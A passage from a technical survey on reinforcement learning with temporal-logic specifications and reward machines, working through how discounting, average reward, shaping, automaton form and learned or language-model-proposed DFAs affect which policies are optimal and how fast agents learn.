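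Speed does not affect the objective, so a route certain to succeed in 20 steps is as good as one certain to succeed in 2,000. In a task without a deadline, the agent may therefore never finish. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) gives an example in which the agent freely chooses between states 0 and 1 at each step and must eventually reach state 1. Staying in state 0 is always among the best actions, because the agent can still move to state 1 on the next step. But an agent that always stays never reaches state 1, so its policy scores 0 even though each action has the highest possible value, 1.

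With a fixed deadline, the agent cannot put off moving forever, because only moving succeeds on the last possible step. Discounting also prevents endless delay, because a later success is worth less. A method that removes the discount factor therefore needs another way to make the agent act, such as breaking ties in favour of the shorter route (own observation).

Satisfaction probability can also depend on very small differences between environments. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, consider an agent that must stay in a safe state forever and has two actions. One is perfectly safe, and the other leaves the safe state with a tiny probability δ on each step. Repeating the safe action succeeds with probability 1. Repeating the other one fails eventually, so it succeeds with probability 0. However small δ is, the agent must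 find out which action is which, and the number of trials this takes has no upper limit unless the agent knows something about δ. For this reason, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high probability and after a bounded number of mistakes, for every LTL formula. (LTL is the version of the logic for infinite sequences.)

### Making the return match the satisfaction probability

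Most learning algorithms maximise discounted return, so researchers have looked for conditions under which the policy with the highest return is also the most likely to satisfy the specification.

The simplest condition under which the two objectives agree is a deterministic environment. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) makes this assumption when it converts a formula to a reward machine that outputs 1 on accepting transitions and 0 otherwise. If each plan either succeeds or fails with certainty, successful plans have a positive return and the rest have a return of 0. Discounting then affects only the choice among successful plans, favouring the fastest. The assumption excludes the choice between the safe and fast routes, where one plan succeeds only some of the time. The agreement also depends on giving no reward for failure. The robot that did not deliver its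 coffee was in a deterministic environment too, but it had a second source of reward (own observation).

If chance does play a part, the designer can use a discount factor close enough to 1. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) proves that a suitable discount factor and a suitable upper limit on the rewards always exist for its reward scheme. The limit matters because, as the *DeepLTL* example showed, raising the discount factor alone may not be enough. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives formulas for both the discount factor and the limit. Their inputs include bounds on how much discounting a successful run incurs before and after it settles into its final, accepting part. The designer has to get these bounds from knowledge of the environment or assumptions about it.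 A discount factor that is safe in one building may therefore be too low in another, even if the task formula is the same.

A discount factor of exactly 1 also causes other problems. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) studies a reward with two discount factors. As both approach 1, the value approaches the satisfaction probability. Some later work sets one of them to exactly 1, and the Bellman equation then has several solutions. For a waiting state with a reward of 0, the equation without discounting is V = V, which every number satisfies, whereas γ = 0.9 gives V = 0.9V, whose only solution is 0 (own example).

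Another method, eventual discounting, discounts visits to accepting states but not the steps between them (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023, *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*). The first accepting visit is worth γ, the second γ², and so on, however many steps separate them. In the *DeepLTL* example, the sure action then returns γ/(1 − γ), and the uncertain action returns 0.99 times as much. For the two routes, with γ = 0.9 and a reward on every step after delivery, the safe route returns 9 and the fast one 7.2, so the returns have the same ratio as the probabilities (own calculation).

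Voloshin and colleagues describe the resulting policy as the one with the highest probability of satisfying the formula. *DeepLTL* restates the guarantee as a bound on how far that policy can fall short:

shortfall ≤ 2 log(1/γ) × O

O is the highest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes in runs that eventually fail. If O is 3 and γ is 0.99, the shortfall is at most about 0.06 (own calculation). To get a useful number from the bound, a designer must know O, which depends on the environment. *DeepLTL* recommends the method for cases where success matters more than efficiency.

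### Average reward with a reward machine

If the reward machine keeps giving rewards after success, the average reward per step can replace the discounted sum. A robot that delivers the coffee and then receives 1 on every step has a long-run average of 1, whether the delivery took 5 steps or 5,000. The safe route therefore averages 1 and the fast route 0.8, which are their probabilities of success (own calculation). This doesn't work for every machine, as the patrolling robot example shows. When that robot was rewarded per round, the risky plan still had the higher average, because the robot completed rounds faster after repairing the wire.

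*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that a suitable reward machine exists for every LTL formula and, more generally, every property of infinite sequences that a finite automaton can recognise. The paper aims for a translation that works without knowing the transition probabilities, and cites earlier work showing that no such translation exists for discounted rewards.

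The reward has to depend on the history. In the paper's example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. It can stay where it is or drive to the station and back. If each move had a fixed reward, a car that visits the station once and then stays put forever would have the same long-run average reward as a car that never visits, because both end up repeating the same move. A reward machine can distinguish the two cars by tracking whether there have been no visits, one visit or more than one, and it gives a reward of 1 per step only after exactly one visit.

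The general construction pairs the environment with the automaton and looks for groups of states in which the agent can remain forever while satisfying the specification. It then fixes one action for every state in such a group. The machine gives a reward of 1 on each step until the agent deviates from those actions. Without this restriction, the agent could collect the reward while staying in a part of the group that contains no accepting state. With this construction, the patrolling robot would receive 1 per step of its chosen circuit instead of 1 per round, so a shorter circuit would no longer yield more reward (own application).

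Under this machine, a policy's average reward never exceeds its satisfaction probability. For every policy, there is also another whose average reward is at least the first one's satisfaction probability. A policy within 0.05 of the best average reward is therefore also within 0.05 of the best satisfaction probability.

The result has three practical limitations. First, the machine has to read the environment's states and actions, because earlier work showed that a machine reading only labels cannot achieve this result in general. It is therefore not a reward machine in the narrow sense used here, and a designer can't build it from the formula alone. Second, if the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine has to record all those it has seen, which makes it exponentially large. Third, the agent is guaranteed to learn the best policy only in the limit. The paper's algorithm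 solves a series of discounted problems with γ = 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3, …, with no bound on how long it takes to reach a good policy.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a more practical method for a smaller class of tasks. It covers specifications that no finite beginning of a run can violate, such as "visit every room again and again", but not "never break a decoration". The environment must also let the agent get from any state to any other, so that it can recover from mistakes and learn in one continuous run. Adding an automaton can destroy this property, for example if the automaton has a state it can never leave, so the paper constructs reward machines that preserve it. In the paper's experiments, the method found optimal policies without resets, including on tasks where earlier methods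 failed.

### Discounting inside the formula

Instead of making the return match the formula, Alur and colleagues change what the formula means. They use discounted LTL, an existing logic in which each temporal operator has a discount factor λ and a formula has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. Counting positions from 0:

- "eventually p" has the value λⁿ, where n is the first position at which p holds, and 0 if p never holds.
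- "always p" has the value 1 − λⁿ, where n is the first position at which p fails, and 1 if p never fails.
- "φ and ψ" has the smaller of the two values, and "not φ" has 1 minus the value of φ.

If all operators in the formula share one discount factor λ, there is a reward machine whose discounted return equals the formula's value on every infinite sequence. The construction builds a machine for each subformula, starting with the innermost. For a single event p, the machine gives a reward of 1 − λ on every step if p holds at the start, so the discounted rewards add up to 1, and gives 0 otherwise. For "not φ", the construction replaces each reward r in φ's machine with (1 − λ) − r. For "φ or ψ", the new machine tracks the difference between the two formulas' running totals and switches to one formula's machine once the other's total can no longer catch up.

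Different discount factors in one formula can make a finite machine impossible. Alur and colleagues give an example in which the best time to act depends on how long the agent has already waited. Since the wait can be arbitrarily long, the agent needs unlimited memory to choose optimally.

Discounting makes the formulas easier to learn. In the example with the tiny risk δ, if λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.0001, repeating the slightly unsafe action has a value of about 0.990, compared with 1 for the safe one. Confusing the two therefore lowers the value by only about 0.01 (own calculation). Alur and colleagues show that a learning algorithm with guarantees exists for all discounted LTL formulas, even those with several discount factors.

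The return matches the formula's value, but that value is still not the probability of success. "Eventually deliver" with λ = 0.9 has a value of 0.135 on the safe route and 0.525 on the fast one, the same as the discounted returns (own calculation). The preference for speed is now part of the specification, where a reader can see it.

A trace that fails the ordinary formula can have a higher value than one that satisfies it. Under the two-clause coffee formula with λ = 0.9, if the robot picks up coffee on the first step, delivers it on the second and breaks a decoration on the third, "always not d" has the value 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is also the value of the whole formula. If the robot picks up coffee on the first step, delivers it on the twentieth and never breaks anything, the formula's value is 0.135 (own calculation).

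Formulas that accept the same traces in ordinary LTL can have different values in discounted LTL. "Always p and eventually not p" can never be true in ordinary LTL, so it is equivalent to "false". With discounting, "false" has the value 0, but Alur and colleagues show that an agent can get close to 0.5 on the contradictory formula by keeping p true for a while and then making it false. With λ = 0.99, the best time to switch is after 69 steps. Simplifying a formula by the rules of ordinary LTL before applying the discounts can therefore change the best policy (own observation).

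### Speed, cost and partial success

The main objection to using satisfaction probability alone is that it ignores speed, cost and partial success, which are often part of the task. Hahn and colleagues describe a robot that has to bring mail and coffee to an office. Either order completes the task, but the robot should preferably fetch the mail first so the coffee doesn't get cold. A formula that required this order would count coffee-first deliveries as failures, and a formula that allowed both orders would express no preference. Rewards can express the preference without changing what counts as success.

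Several papers keep both the specification and the reward by ranking satisfaction above reward. Hahn and colleagues mark some of a reward machine's transitions as accepting. The agent first maximises the probability of taking these transitions infinitely often, and only then the discounted reward. With this change, their patrolling robot learned to avoid the wire. Kazemi and colleagues use the same order with average reward. Raskin and Tsai (2024), in *Synthesis from LTL with Reward Optimization in Sampled Oblivious Environments*, are stricter, requiring the system to satisfy the formula whatever the environment does. A reward machine then scores the remaining behaviours by their long-run average reward.

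Ranking satisfaction first does not fix a badly chosen reward. In the earlier example, where the robot receives 1 per step for unbroken decorations and 5 for a delivery, it would now have to deliver eventually, but it could choose when. Delivering at step N gives a return of 10 − 4 × 0.9ᴺ⁻¹. This increases with N, so no policy is best among those that deliver (own calculation).

A strict ranking also prevents trade-offs. It places a route that succeeds with probability 0.9999 in 10,000 steps above one that succeeds with probability 0.9998 in five (own example). *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) describes two objectives for planning problems in which failure is sometimes unavoidable. The first is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal and then minimise the expected cost of the runs that reach it. The second is to give failure a finite penalty D and minimise the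 total expected cost. Under the second objective, the agent may give up and incur the penalty D in any state where reaching the goal would cost at least D. With D = 100 and a cost of 1 per step, the robot abandons a delivery that is certain to succeed but takes 120 steps (own example). Whether that is a mistake depends on the value of the delivery, which the accepted language does not specify.

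## How the form of a machine affects learning

Two machines that output the same rewards on every trace make the same behaviour optimal, but an agent may need more experience to learn that behaviour with one machine than with the other. With some learning methods, the choice of machine states also changes the behaviour the agent settles on.

### Duplicate states

Suppose both deliveries in the coffee-or-mail task earn a reward of 1 and end the episode, but the designer keeps the four-state machine. Its "with coffee" and "with mail" states are then equivalent, and the three-state machine has a single "carrying" state instead.

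By the theorem of Xu and colleagues, every action has the same value in two equivalent states if the robot acts optimally afterwards. For γ below 1, the proof works by induction on the number of steps left:

1. Equivalent states move to equivalent states on every label. If a continuation separated the next states, the same continuation with the label in front would separate the original ones.
2. With one step left, the value of an action is its expected reward. The environment produces labels with the same probabilities whichever state the machine is in, and equivalent states output the same reward on each label, so the values agree.
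3. If the values agree with k − 1 steps left, they also agree with k steps left, because each one is an expected reward plus the discounted value of an equivalent next state.
4. As k grows, these values approach the optimal ones, so the optimal values agree too.

Ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP does not use this equality. It keeps one table entry for each combination of cell, machine state and action, and each step updates only the entry for the current combination. The office grid of Xu and colleagues has 108 cells and four actions, so each machine state needs 432 entries. The state "done" needs none because the episode is over, so the smaller machine needs 864 entries and the larger one 1,296. With the larger machine, a robot that has delivered only coffee, even a hundred times, has learned nothing about reaching the office with mail. If it picks up each item half the time, it needs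 about twice as many deliveries as with the smaller machine to learn both routes equally well (own calculation).

The theorem also lets a designer replace a machine during training. Xu and colleagues copy the table of each old state to every equivalent state of the new machine. If several old states are equivalent to one new state, their procedure keeps the last table copied, which may be the least trained. Tables can also carry over between machines that differ only by scaling and potential-based shaping, if the designer multiplies each entry by k and subtracts the potential of its state (own observations).

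Duplicate states can be useful if the robot cannot see where it is. Suppose the coffee machine is at the left end of a corridor, the mail room is at the right end and the office is in the middle, and the robot sees only identical walls. It should go right in the state "with coffee" and left in the state "with mail". If the designer merges the two states, the robot can no longer tell which way to go (own example). The theorem doesn't apply here because it compares action values for a known cell.

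### Reusing one experience in every machine state

Toro Icarte and colleagues describe two methods that learn about all machine states at once. They are Q-learning for reward machines (QRM) and counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). Both require the agent to have the machine itself, not just the rewards it outputs. With tables, each step works as follows:

1. The robot is in cell s and the machine is in state u. The robot chooses an action a using the table for u and arrives in cell s′.
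2. The labelling function gives the label for this move.
3. For every non-terminal machine state v, the program looks up the reward r that the machine would have output from v on this label, and the state v′ it would have moved to.
4. The program moves each entry qᵥ(s, a) towards r plus γ times the highest value in the table for v′ at s′. If v′ is terminal, it moves the entry towards r alone.
5. The robot continues from s′, with the machine in the state that it really reached.

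If the robot walks into the office before it has any coffee, ordinary Q-learning records only that this move earned nothing in "start". QRM and CRM also record that the same move would have earned 1 in "carrying", so the robot learns the last part of the task before it has completed the first.

QRM and CRM make identical updates when they use tables. With neural networks, QRM trains a separate network for each machine state, while CRM trains one network that receives the machine state as an input. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with tables converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The invented experiences don't prevent convergence because the environment moves from s to s′ with the same probability whatever state the machine is in.

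Duplicate states don't slow learning in either method when it uses tables (own derivation). If the tables for "with coffee" and "with mail" start out equal, every experience gives both tables the same reward and the same next value, so they stay equal. The robot then chooses its actions with the same probabilities as it would with the smaller machine. This requires the program to compute all the new values before it stores any. The duplicate state only takes more memory and computing time, here three updates per step instead of two.

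This exact equality does not hold with neural networks. QRM has to train another network for the duplicate state. In CRM, the duplicate state changes the mix of training data, because CRM stores one experience per machine state in a buffer at each step and trains on random samples from it. The share of stored experiences that are about carrying an item rises from half with the smaller machine to two thirds with the larger one. A buffer for 600,000 experiences also holds only the last 200,000 steps with the larger machine, compared with 300,000 with the smaller one (own calculation).

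Toro Icarte and colleagues also present a hierarchical method, HRM, which can converge to different behaviour for equivalent machines. HRM trains one sub-policy for each transition between machine states, and a higher-level policy chooses among them. Each sub-policy learns to make its transition as soon as possible. In an office with two coffee machines, the sub-policy for picking up coffee therefore goes to the nearer one, even if the other is on a faster route overall.

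A duplicate state can correct this. Suppose that coffee machine A is 3 steps from the robot and 10 from the office, while B is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the office (own example). With a single "carrying" state, HRM goes to A and delivers at step 13, for a return of 0.282 at γ = 0.9. If the labels distinguish the two coffee machines, the designer can use a separate "carrying" state for each. HRM then has a sub-policy for each machine, and the higher-level policy can learn to choose B, for a return of 0.430. Minimising the reward machine would merge the two states, and HRM would take the slower route again.

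### Shaping by distance to acceptance

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but can help an agent find it sooner. The potential can come from the automaton itself. Camacho and colleagues mention one from their earlier work that uses the smallest number of transitions from a state to any accepting state. In the coffee DFA, this distance is 2 from "start", 1 from "carrying" and 0 from "delivered". "Broken" has no path to acceptance, so the designer has to choose a finite number for it.

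If the potential is minus the distance and γ is 0.9, picking up coffee from "start" adds 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 to the reward, while an idle step there adds 0.2 (own calculation).

The distance is the length of the shortest continuation that completes an accepted trace, so any two DFAs for the same language give the same distance after the same trace, even if they have duplicate states. Other measures of progress lack this property. For example, suppose a designer gives a bonus for each new machine state and splits "carrying" into two equivalent states, with { } leading from the first to the second. The robot then earns a bonus for waiting (own example).

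The potential also depends on which labels are possible. If c and o could both hold in one step, the label {c, o} alone would satisfy the coffee formula. "Start" would then be one transition from acceptance, the same as "carrying", and the potential would no longer rise when the robot picks up coffee (own observation).

Potentials can also come from the value of each machine state, as in the shaped office machine. Duplicate states don't affect these values either, but the rule for giving rewards and the reward amounts do. The table shows this for the two-clause coffee formula with γ = 0.9 and no time limit (own calculations).

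| Rewards | Values of start, carrying, delivered | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on first entry | 0.9, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 5 on first entry | 4.5, 5, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 1 on every accepted prefix | 9, 10, 10 | 2, 1, 0 |

Potentials based on distance to acceptance do not reflect differences in value. If coffee earns 1 and mail earns 5, picking up either item still earns the same shaping bonus of 1.1, because either one brings the robot one transition closer to acceptance. Potentials equal to the values would give −3.6 for picking up coffee and 0 for picking up mail (own calculation). The best policy is the same with either kind of potential, but with distances the robot gets no early sign that mail is worth more.

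For a learner with tables, shaping has the same effect as a choice of starting values. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, credit Wiewiora (2003) with relating the two. To see why, compare a learner that starts with zeros and receives shaped rewards with one that starts with Φ(x) in every entry for state x and receives the original rewards. Suppose that each entry of the first learner equals the second learner's entry minus Φ(x). After the same step from x to x′, the first learner's correction is

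r + γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) + γ(max q(x′) − Φ(x′)) − (q(x, a) − Φ(x)) = r + γ max q(x′) − q(x, a)

where q is the second learner's table. This is exactly the second learner's correction, so the gap between the tables stays the same. Within each state the two learners also rank the actions identically, so they behave alike (own derivation).

The shaped office machine has potentials of −0.9 for "start" and −1.0 for "carrying", so the equivalent unshaped learner starts with −0.9 in every entry for "start". With a learning rate of 1, an idle step raises its entry to −0.81, but stepping on a decoration raises its entry to 0. Until the robot learns a route to a delivery, it therefore rates breaking decorations above walking around. If the potentials' signs are reversed, every entry for "start" begins at 0.9, an idle step lowers its entry to 0.81 and breaking a decoration lowers its entry to 0. The robot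 then prefers moves it hasn't tried and avoids the decorations (own calculation).

### Experiments with the same task and different rewards

In 2019, Camacho and colleagues tested the potentials with the original signs and found that shaping helped in two of three environments. They compared ordinary Q-learning, QRM and QRM with shaping, running each method 30 times per environment. The environments were the office grid with four tasks, a Minecraft-like grid with ten, and WaterWorld, also with ten, where the agent has to touch moving coloured balls. Before shaping, every task gave a reward of 1 on completion and 0 otherwise.

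Shaping made QRM learn considerably faster on the two grids but gave no benefit in WaterWorld, the only environment tested with neural networks. The accepted traces were the same with and without shaping, so the comparison within each environment is fair. But WaterWorld also has continuous movement and different tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that the neural networks were the reason shaping didn't help there. None of the three learners used the reversed signs.

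Malegaonkar and colleagues changed the rewards more drastically in a study from August 2026. Their agents see only part of the environment and have to remember the rest. In one environment, MysteryPath, the agent has to reach a goal along an invisible path. If it steps off the path, it returns to the start, but the path stays where it was. The researchers trained six network architectures under four rewards:

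- The sparse reward is 1 for reaching the goal.
- The penalty reward also subtracts 1/128 for each step off the path.
- The aligned reward also gives 0.1 for progress along the path.
- The distractor reward also gives 0.1/128 for re-entering a tile the agent already knows.

They also tested each combination with and without two exploration bonuses. One of these, E3B, rewards observations that differ from earlier ones in the same episode. Each combination had ten runs of 20 million steps. The table shows, for three of the architectures, the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal. GRU is an older type of recurrent network, and the other two are newer designs.

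| Reward | GRU, no bonus | GRU, E3B | RetNet, no bonus | RetNet, E3B | GatedDeltaNet, no bonus | GatedDeltaNet, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Penalty | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Aligned | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Distractor | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.62 |

Every row used the same definition of success, so acceptance was fixed. More frequent rewards did not help by themselves. The aligned and distractor rewards are about equally frequent, but without a bonus, RetNet succeeded in 75% of episodes with the aligned rewards and 7% with the distractor rewards.

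It is less clear that the best policy also stayed the same. Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that it did for the distractor, because collecting the distractor reward forever is worth less than reaching the goal. At γ = 0.995 it is worth about 0.16, compared with 1 for the goal (own calculation). They make the same claim for the penalty because an agent can avoid falling off the path. But an agent can avoid every fall only if it knows the path, which here it must find by trial and error. Ignoring discounting, an agent that reaches the goal in 16% of episodes earns less than one that stands still if it falls more than about 20 times per episode (own calculation). The trained agents did stay on safe tiles until time ran out. The aligned reward is a plain bonus for progress, so the shaping theorem does not guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

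A second environment compares the timing of rewards more cleanly. The agent sees ten symbols and must then repeat them in reverse order. One version gives a tenth of the reward for each correct symbol, and the other gives the same total at the end. Without a bonus, GRU recalled the whole sequence in 91% of episodes with the first version and 90% with the second, while RetNet never did with either. More frequent rewards made almost no difference here, although discounting at γ = 0.99 makes the first version's total worth about 5% more (own calculation).

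Malegaonkar and colleagues point out that a reward machine for MysteryPath needs just one non-terminal state to output the sparse reward, because the reward depends only on reaching the visible goal. The agent, however, has to remember the path. A larger machine that recorded which tiles were safe would give the same rewards, and the agent could use the additional states to decide where to step (own observation).

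Allchin's *When Does Reward Teach State?* (July 2026) varies the training method while keeping the accepted language and the reward fixed. An agent sees a sequence of symbols and chooses about half of them, while the environment draws the rest at random. A DFA reads the sequence, and the agent earns 1 if the final state is accepting. The agent never sees the DFA's state. One task, parity, accepts sequences with an even number of 1s. Another accepts binary numbers divisible by 3.

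Allchin compared two training algorithms, A2C and the usually stronger PPO. With each algorithm, every step received either the full final reward or a share that shrank the longer before the reward the step came. The table gives success rates as a share of the best achievable rate, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Parity | Divisible by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| A2C, equal credit | 0.66 | 0.51 |
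| A2C, discounted credit | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| PPO, equal credit | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| PPO, discounted credit | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The 95% intervals reach ±0.18, so the smaller differences are uncertain. With five times as much training, A2C with equal credit rose from 0.51 to 0.95 on divisibility by 3 but still did no better than random play on parity. The same reward can therefore look impossible or easy to learn from, depending on the task and training method.

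Allchin also tested whether a simple classifier could predict the DFA's state from the trained network's activations. On parity, after PPO training with the sparse reward, the classifier was 13 to 20 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common state. The margin was 30 points when the reward included shaping from the optimal values. The shaping potential at the end of an episode may not be 0 here, since the optimal value of a final accepting state is 1. This is harmless because the agent can't change the length of the episode, and the leftover term only adds to the reward for acceptance (own observation).

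The study's largest test used 153 new automata. Of these, 103 were permutation automata, in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same next state. In 86 of the 103, the classifier could not recover the state well enough to pass. Unlike the comparison of training methods, this test did not hold acceptance fixed, because its automata accept different languages.

The agent sees only symbols and rewards, so replacing the hidden DFA with an equivalent one would change nothing for it. The result is therefore not an effect of the automaton's form. However, the replacement can change whether the DFA counts as a permutation automaton. If we give the parity DFA a duplicate initial state that no transition enters, that state and the original "even" state both move to "even" on 0, so the DFA is no longer a permutation automaton. A designer who uses this property as a warning should minimise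 the DFA first (own observation).

### Nondeterministic automata

A nondeterministic automaton accepts a trace if at least one way of choosing among its possible next states leads to acceptance. This defines an accepted language, but in the product MDP the choices have to be made step by step. In the usual product, the agent makes them, so each of its actions pairs an environment action with a next automaton state. The agent has to guess if the right choice depends on future labels.

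A wrong guess can make a run fail even though its trace is in the accepted language. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes two probabilities. The semantic satisfaction probability is the agent's highest achievable probability of producing a sequence in the accepted language. The syntactic satisfaction probability is its highest achievable probability of producing an accepting run in the product. The syntactic probability is never higher than the semantic one, and the two are equal for deterministic automata. An automaton is good for MDPs if they are equal in every finite MDP.

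Schewe and Tang (2023), in *On the Succinctness of Good-for-MDPs Automata*, give an example where the product loses half of the probability. The symbols are 0, 1 and "stop". The automaton accepts sequences in which "stop" never occurs, and those in which a 1 comes just before the first "stop" and only "stop" follows. It has two states:

- In the waiting state, it can stay on 0 or 1. On 1, it can also move to the stopping state.
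- In the stopping state, it can only read "stop", and it stays there.

The environment first produces a 0. Each later symbol is 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/4 and "stop" with probability 1/2. Once "stop" occurs, it repeats forever. These probabilities are reconstructed from the published results. The agent has no influence on the symbols. The semantic satisfaction probability is the probability that the last symbol before the first "stop" is 1, which is 1/4.

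In the product, the agent has to choose the automaton's next state before it sees the next symbol. If it chooses the stopping state, it succeeds only if the next symbol is 1 and the one after it is "stop", which has probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. Waiting first only adds the risk that "stop" comes too early, so the agent can do no better than 1/8, although the environment produces an accepted sequence with probability 1/4. If the agent could see each symbol before choosing, it would reach 1/6, which is still below 1/4 because it would have to guess whether "stop" comes next (own calculation).

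Two automata can accept the same language even when the task is possible with only one of them. Hahn and colleagues describe an automaton that accepts every sequence of the symbols a and b but has to predict each symbol in advance. If a fair coin determines the symbols, the probability of predicting correctly forever is 0. A one-state deterministic automaton accepts the same language and succeeds with probability 1.

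These definitions and results concern infinite traces, where nondeterminism is hard to avoid. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot recognise every language that nondeterministic ones can. Other kinds of deterministic automata can, but Hahn and colleagues note that their acceptance conditions do not translate naturally into rewards. Good-for-MDPs automata keep the simpler Büchi condition without lowering the attainable probability of success.

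The form of a good-for-MDPs automaton can affect how easily an agent learns, even among automata for the same language. Hahn and colleagues recommend automata with few next states to choose from, few opportunities for a wrong choice and a way to recover from wrong choices. They construct automata with at most two next states per symbol. Their experiments indicate that avoiding wrong choices and allowing recovery both help reinforcement learning.

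For LTLf, a designer can avoid the guessing because every formula has a DFA. The standard way to build one from a nondeterministic automaton is to track the set of states that automaton could be in. In Schewe and Tang's example, if we end the trace at the first "stop", the DFA is in {waiting} after a 0 and in {waiting, stopping} after a 1. It accepts if "stop" comes while the set includes the stopping state. The agent has nothing left to choose, and the product accepts with probability 1/4, which is the correct value (own calculation).

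A deterministic automaton (DFA) can need far more states than a nondeterministic one for the same language. Schewe and Tang give the example of traces in which the nth symbol before "stop" is 1. A nondeterministic automaton needs n + 2 states for this language, while a DFA needs at least 2ⁿ because its states must record the last n symbols. For n = 10, that is 12 states versus at least 1,024. On the office grid, tables for 1,024 machine states have 442,368 entries, and QRM would make up to 1,024 updates after every step (own calculation).

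Code written for DFAs may run on a nondeterministic automaton without warning and follow only the first transition listed for each label. In the example, if the transition that stays in the waiting state comes first, the automaton never reaches the stopping state and rejects every trace that contains "stop" (own example). The designer should therefore make the automaton deterministic before building a reward machine from it.

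## Judging a reward machine that was learned from data or written by a language model

The tests so far compare two specifications that somebody can inspect. A program that learns a reward machine has no access to the true machine, only to verdicts on traces, observed rewards or the behaviour of a trained agent. Each kind of evidence supports a different claim of equivalence. A machine written by a language model may come with no evidence, so any claim of equivalence depends on what somebody checks afterwards.

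### Verdicts on traces

If a person marks traces as accepted or rejected, the marks can determine at most the accepted language. The first five reward rules in the earlier table for the coffee task all start from the same language, so marked traces can't distinguish them, however many there are. A finite set of marks determines even less unless the number of states has a known limit, because some larger DFA always matches the marked traces but classifies other traces differently.

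A DFA proposed by a language model is evidence of the same kind. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to act as an expert on American traffic rules and list the steps for a right turn. Further prompts matched the steps to named events and turned them into states and transitions. The resulting DFA narrows the search for a reward machine, because the learner looks for the smallest machine that is compatible with the DFA and reproduces the rewards seen so far.

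A DFA D is compatible with a reward machine if the following holds for every trace σ₁, …, σₖ on which the machine outputs r₁, …, rₖ:

if rₖ > 0, then D accepts σ₁, …, σₖ

The condition works in one direction only. D must accept every trace that ends with a positive reward, but it may also accept traces that earn nothing. A DFA that accepts everything is therefore compatible with every reward machine. The co-safe coffee DFA, which accepts every trace after a delivery, is compatible with all of these machines (own examples):

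- one that gives 1 on the first delivery;
- one that gives 100 on every step from the delivery onwards;
- one that gives 1 only on the second office visit after the coffee;
- one that never gives a reward.

Compatibility therefore does not fix the size or timing of rewards, or even guarantee that success is rewarded. A machine can also fail the condition even though it makes the right behaviour optimal. The shaped office machine gives a reward of 0.09 for idling in "start", so it is incompatible with the coffee DFA, although shaping left the best policy unchanged. If the signs of the potentials are reversed, the delivery reward becomes 1 − 1 = 0 and no transition has a positive reward. That machine is compatible with every DFA, including one that rejects everything (own calculation). A designer who uses this condition should apply it before shaping.

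The learner of Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues can repair an incompatible DFA. If the agent earns a positive reward on a trace that the DFA rejects, the learner adds the trace to the prompt and sends it to the language model to get a new DFA. After a fixed number of requests, the learner continues without a DFA. In the second case study, a car is rewarded for reaching a destination by any route, but the first DFA also required it to pass a particular intersection. The learner detected the conflict and obtained a DFA without that requirement. A DFA that accepts too many traces never triggers a repair, because it rejects no rewarded trace (own observation).

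The paper also describes the machine that allows any route as equivalent to a DFA that prescribes one route. But by the paper's definition, such a DFA is incompatible whenever the car can earn the reward by another route (own observation).

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues report that the proposed DFAs sped up learning by 30%, based on five runs per setting. When the program kept an incompatible DFA without repairing it, learning could take longer than with no DFA.

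### Observed rewards

Rewards contain more information than verdicts, but a learner observes rewards only on attainable traces, which are those the environment can produce with positive probability. Two reward machines are attainable-trace equivalent in an environment if they output the same rewards on every attainable trace. Every policy then has the same expected return under both machines, so they are also policy equivalent in that environment.

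Xu and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns a reward machine and a policy together:

1. Start with any reward machine as the hypothesis.
2. Run an episode, using QRM to choose actions and update the tables for all machine states.
3. Compare the rewards received with those that the hypothesis predicts. If they differ anywhere, store the label-reward trace as a counterexample.
4. After a new counterexample, find the smallest machine that reproduces every stored trace, and make it the new hypothesis.
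5. Return to step 2.

With long enough episodes, the hypothesis eventually agrees with the true machine on every attainable trace, with probability 1. The agent sometimes acts at random, so it always has a positive chance of producing any attainable trace that fits into an episode. The true machine always reproduces the stored traces, so the smallest machine that does so is never larger than the true one. Each counterexample permanently rules out the current hypothesis, and only finitely many machines are small enough to replace it, so the hypothesis must eventually stop changing. Choosing the smallest machine is essential because otherwise the program could add states to memorise each counterexample and never settle.

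The argument also requires that any remaining disagreement be short enough to appear in an episode. For an environment with |S| states and a true machine with n states, Xu and colleagues prove that this episode length is sufficient:

2^(|S|+1) × (n + 1) − 1

The bound is 10,239 steps for ten environment states and a four-state machine, and more than 10³³ for the 108 cells of the office grid (own calculation). It is exponential because the proof converts the environment into a DFA that accepts exactly the attainable traces, and this DFA can need 2^|S| states.

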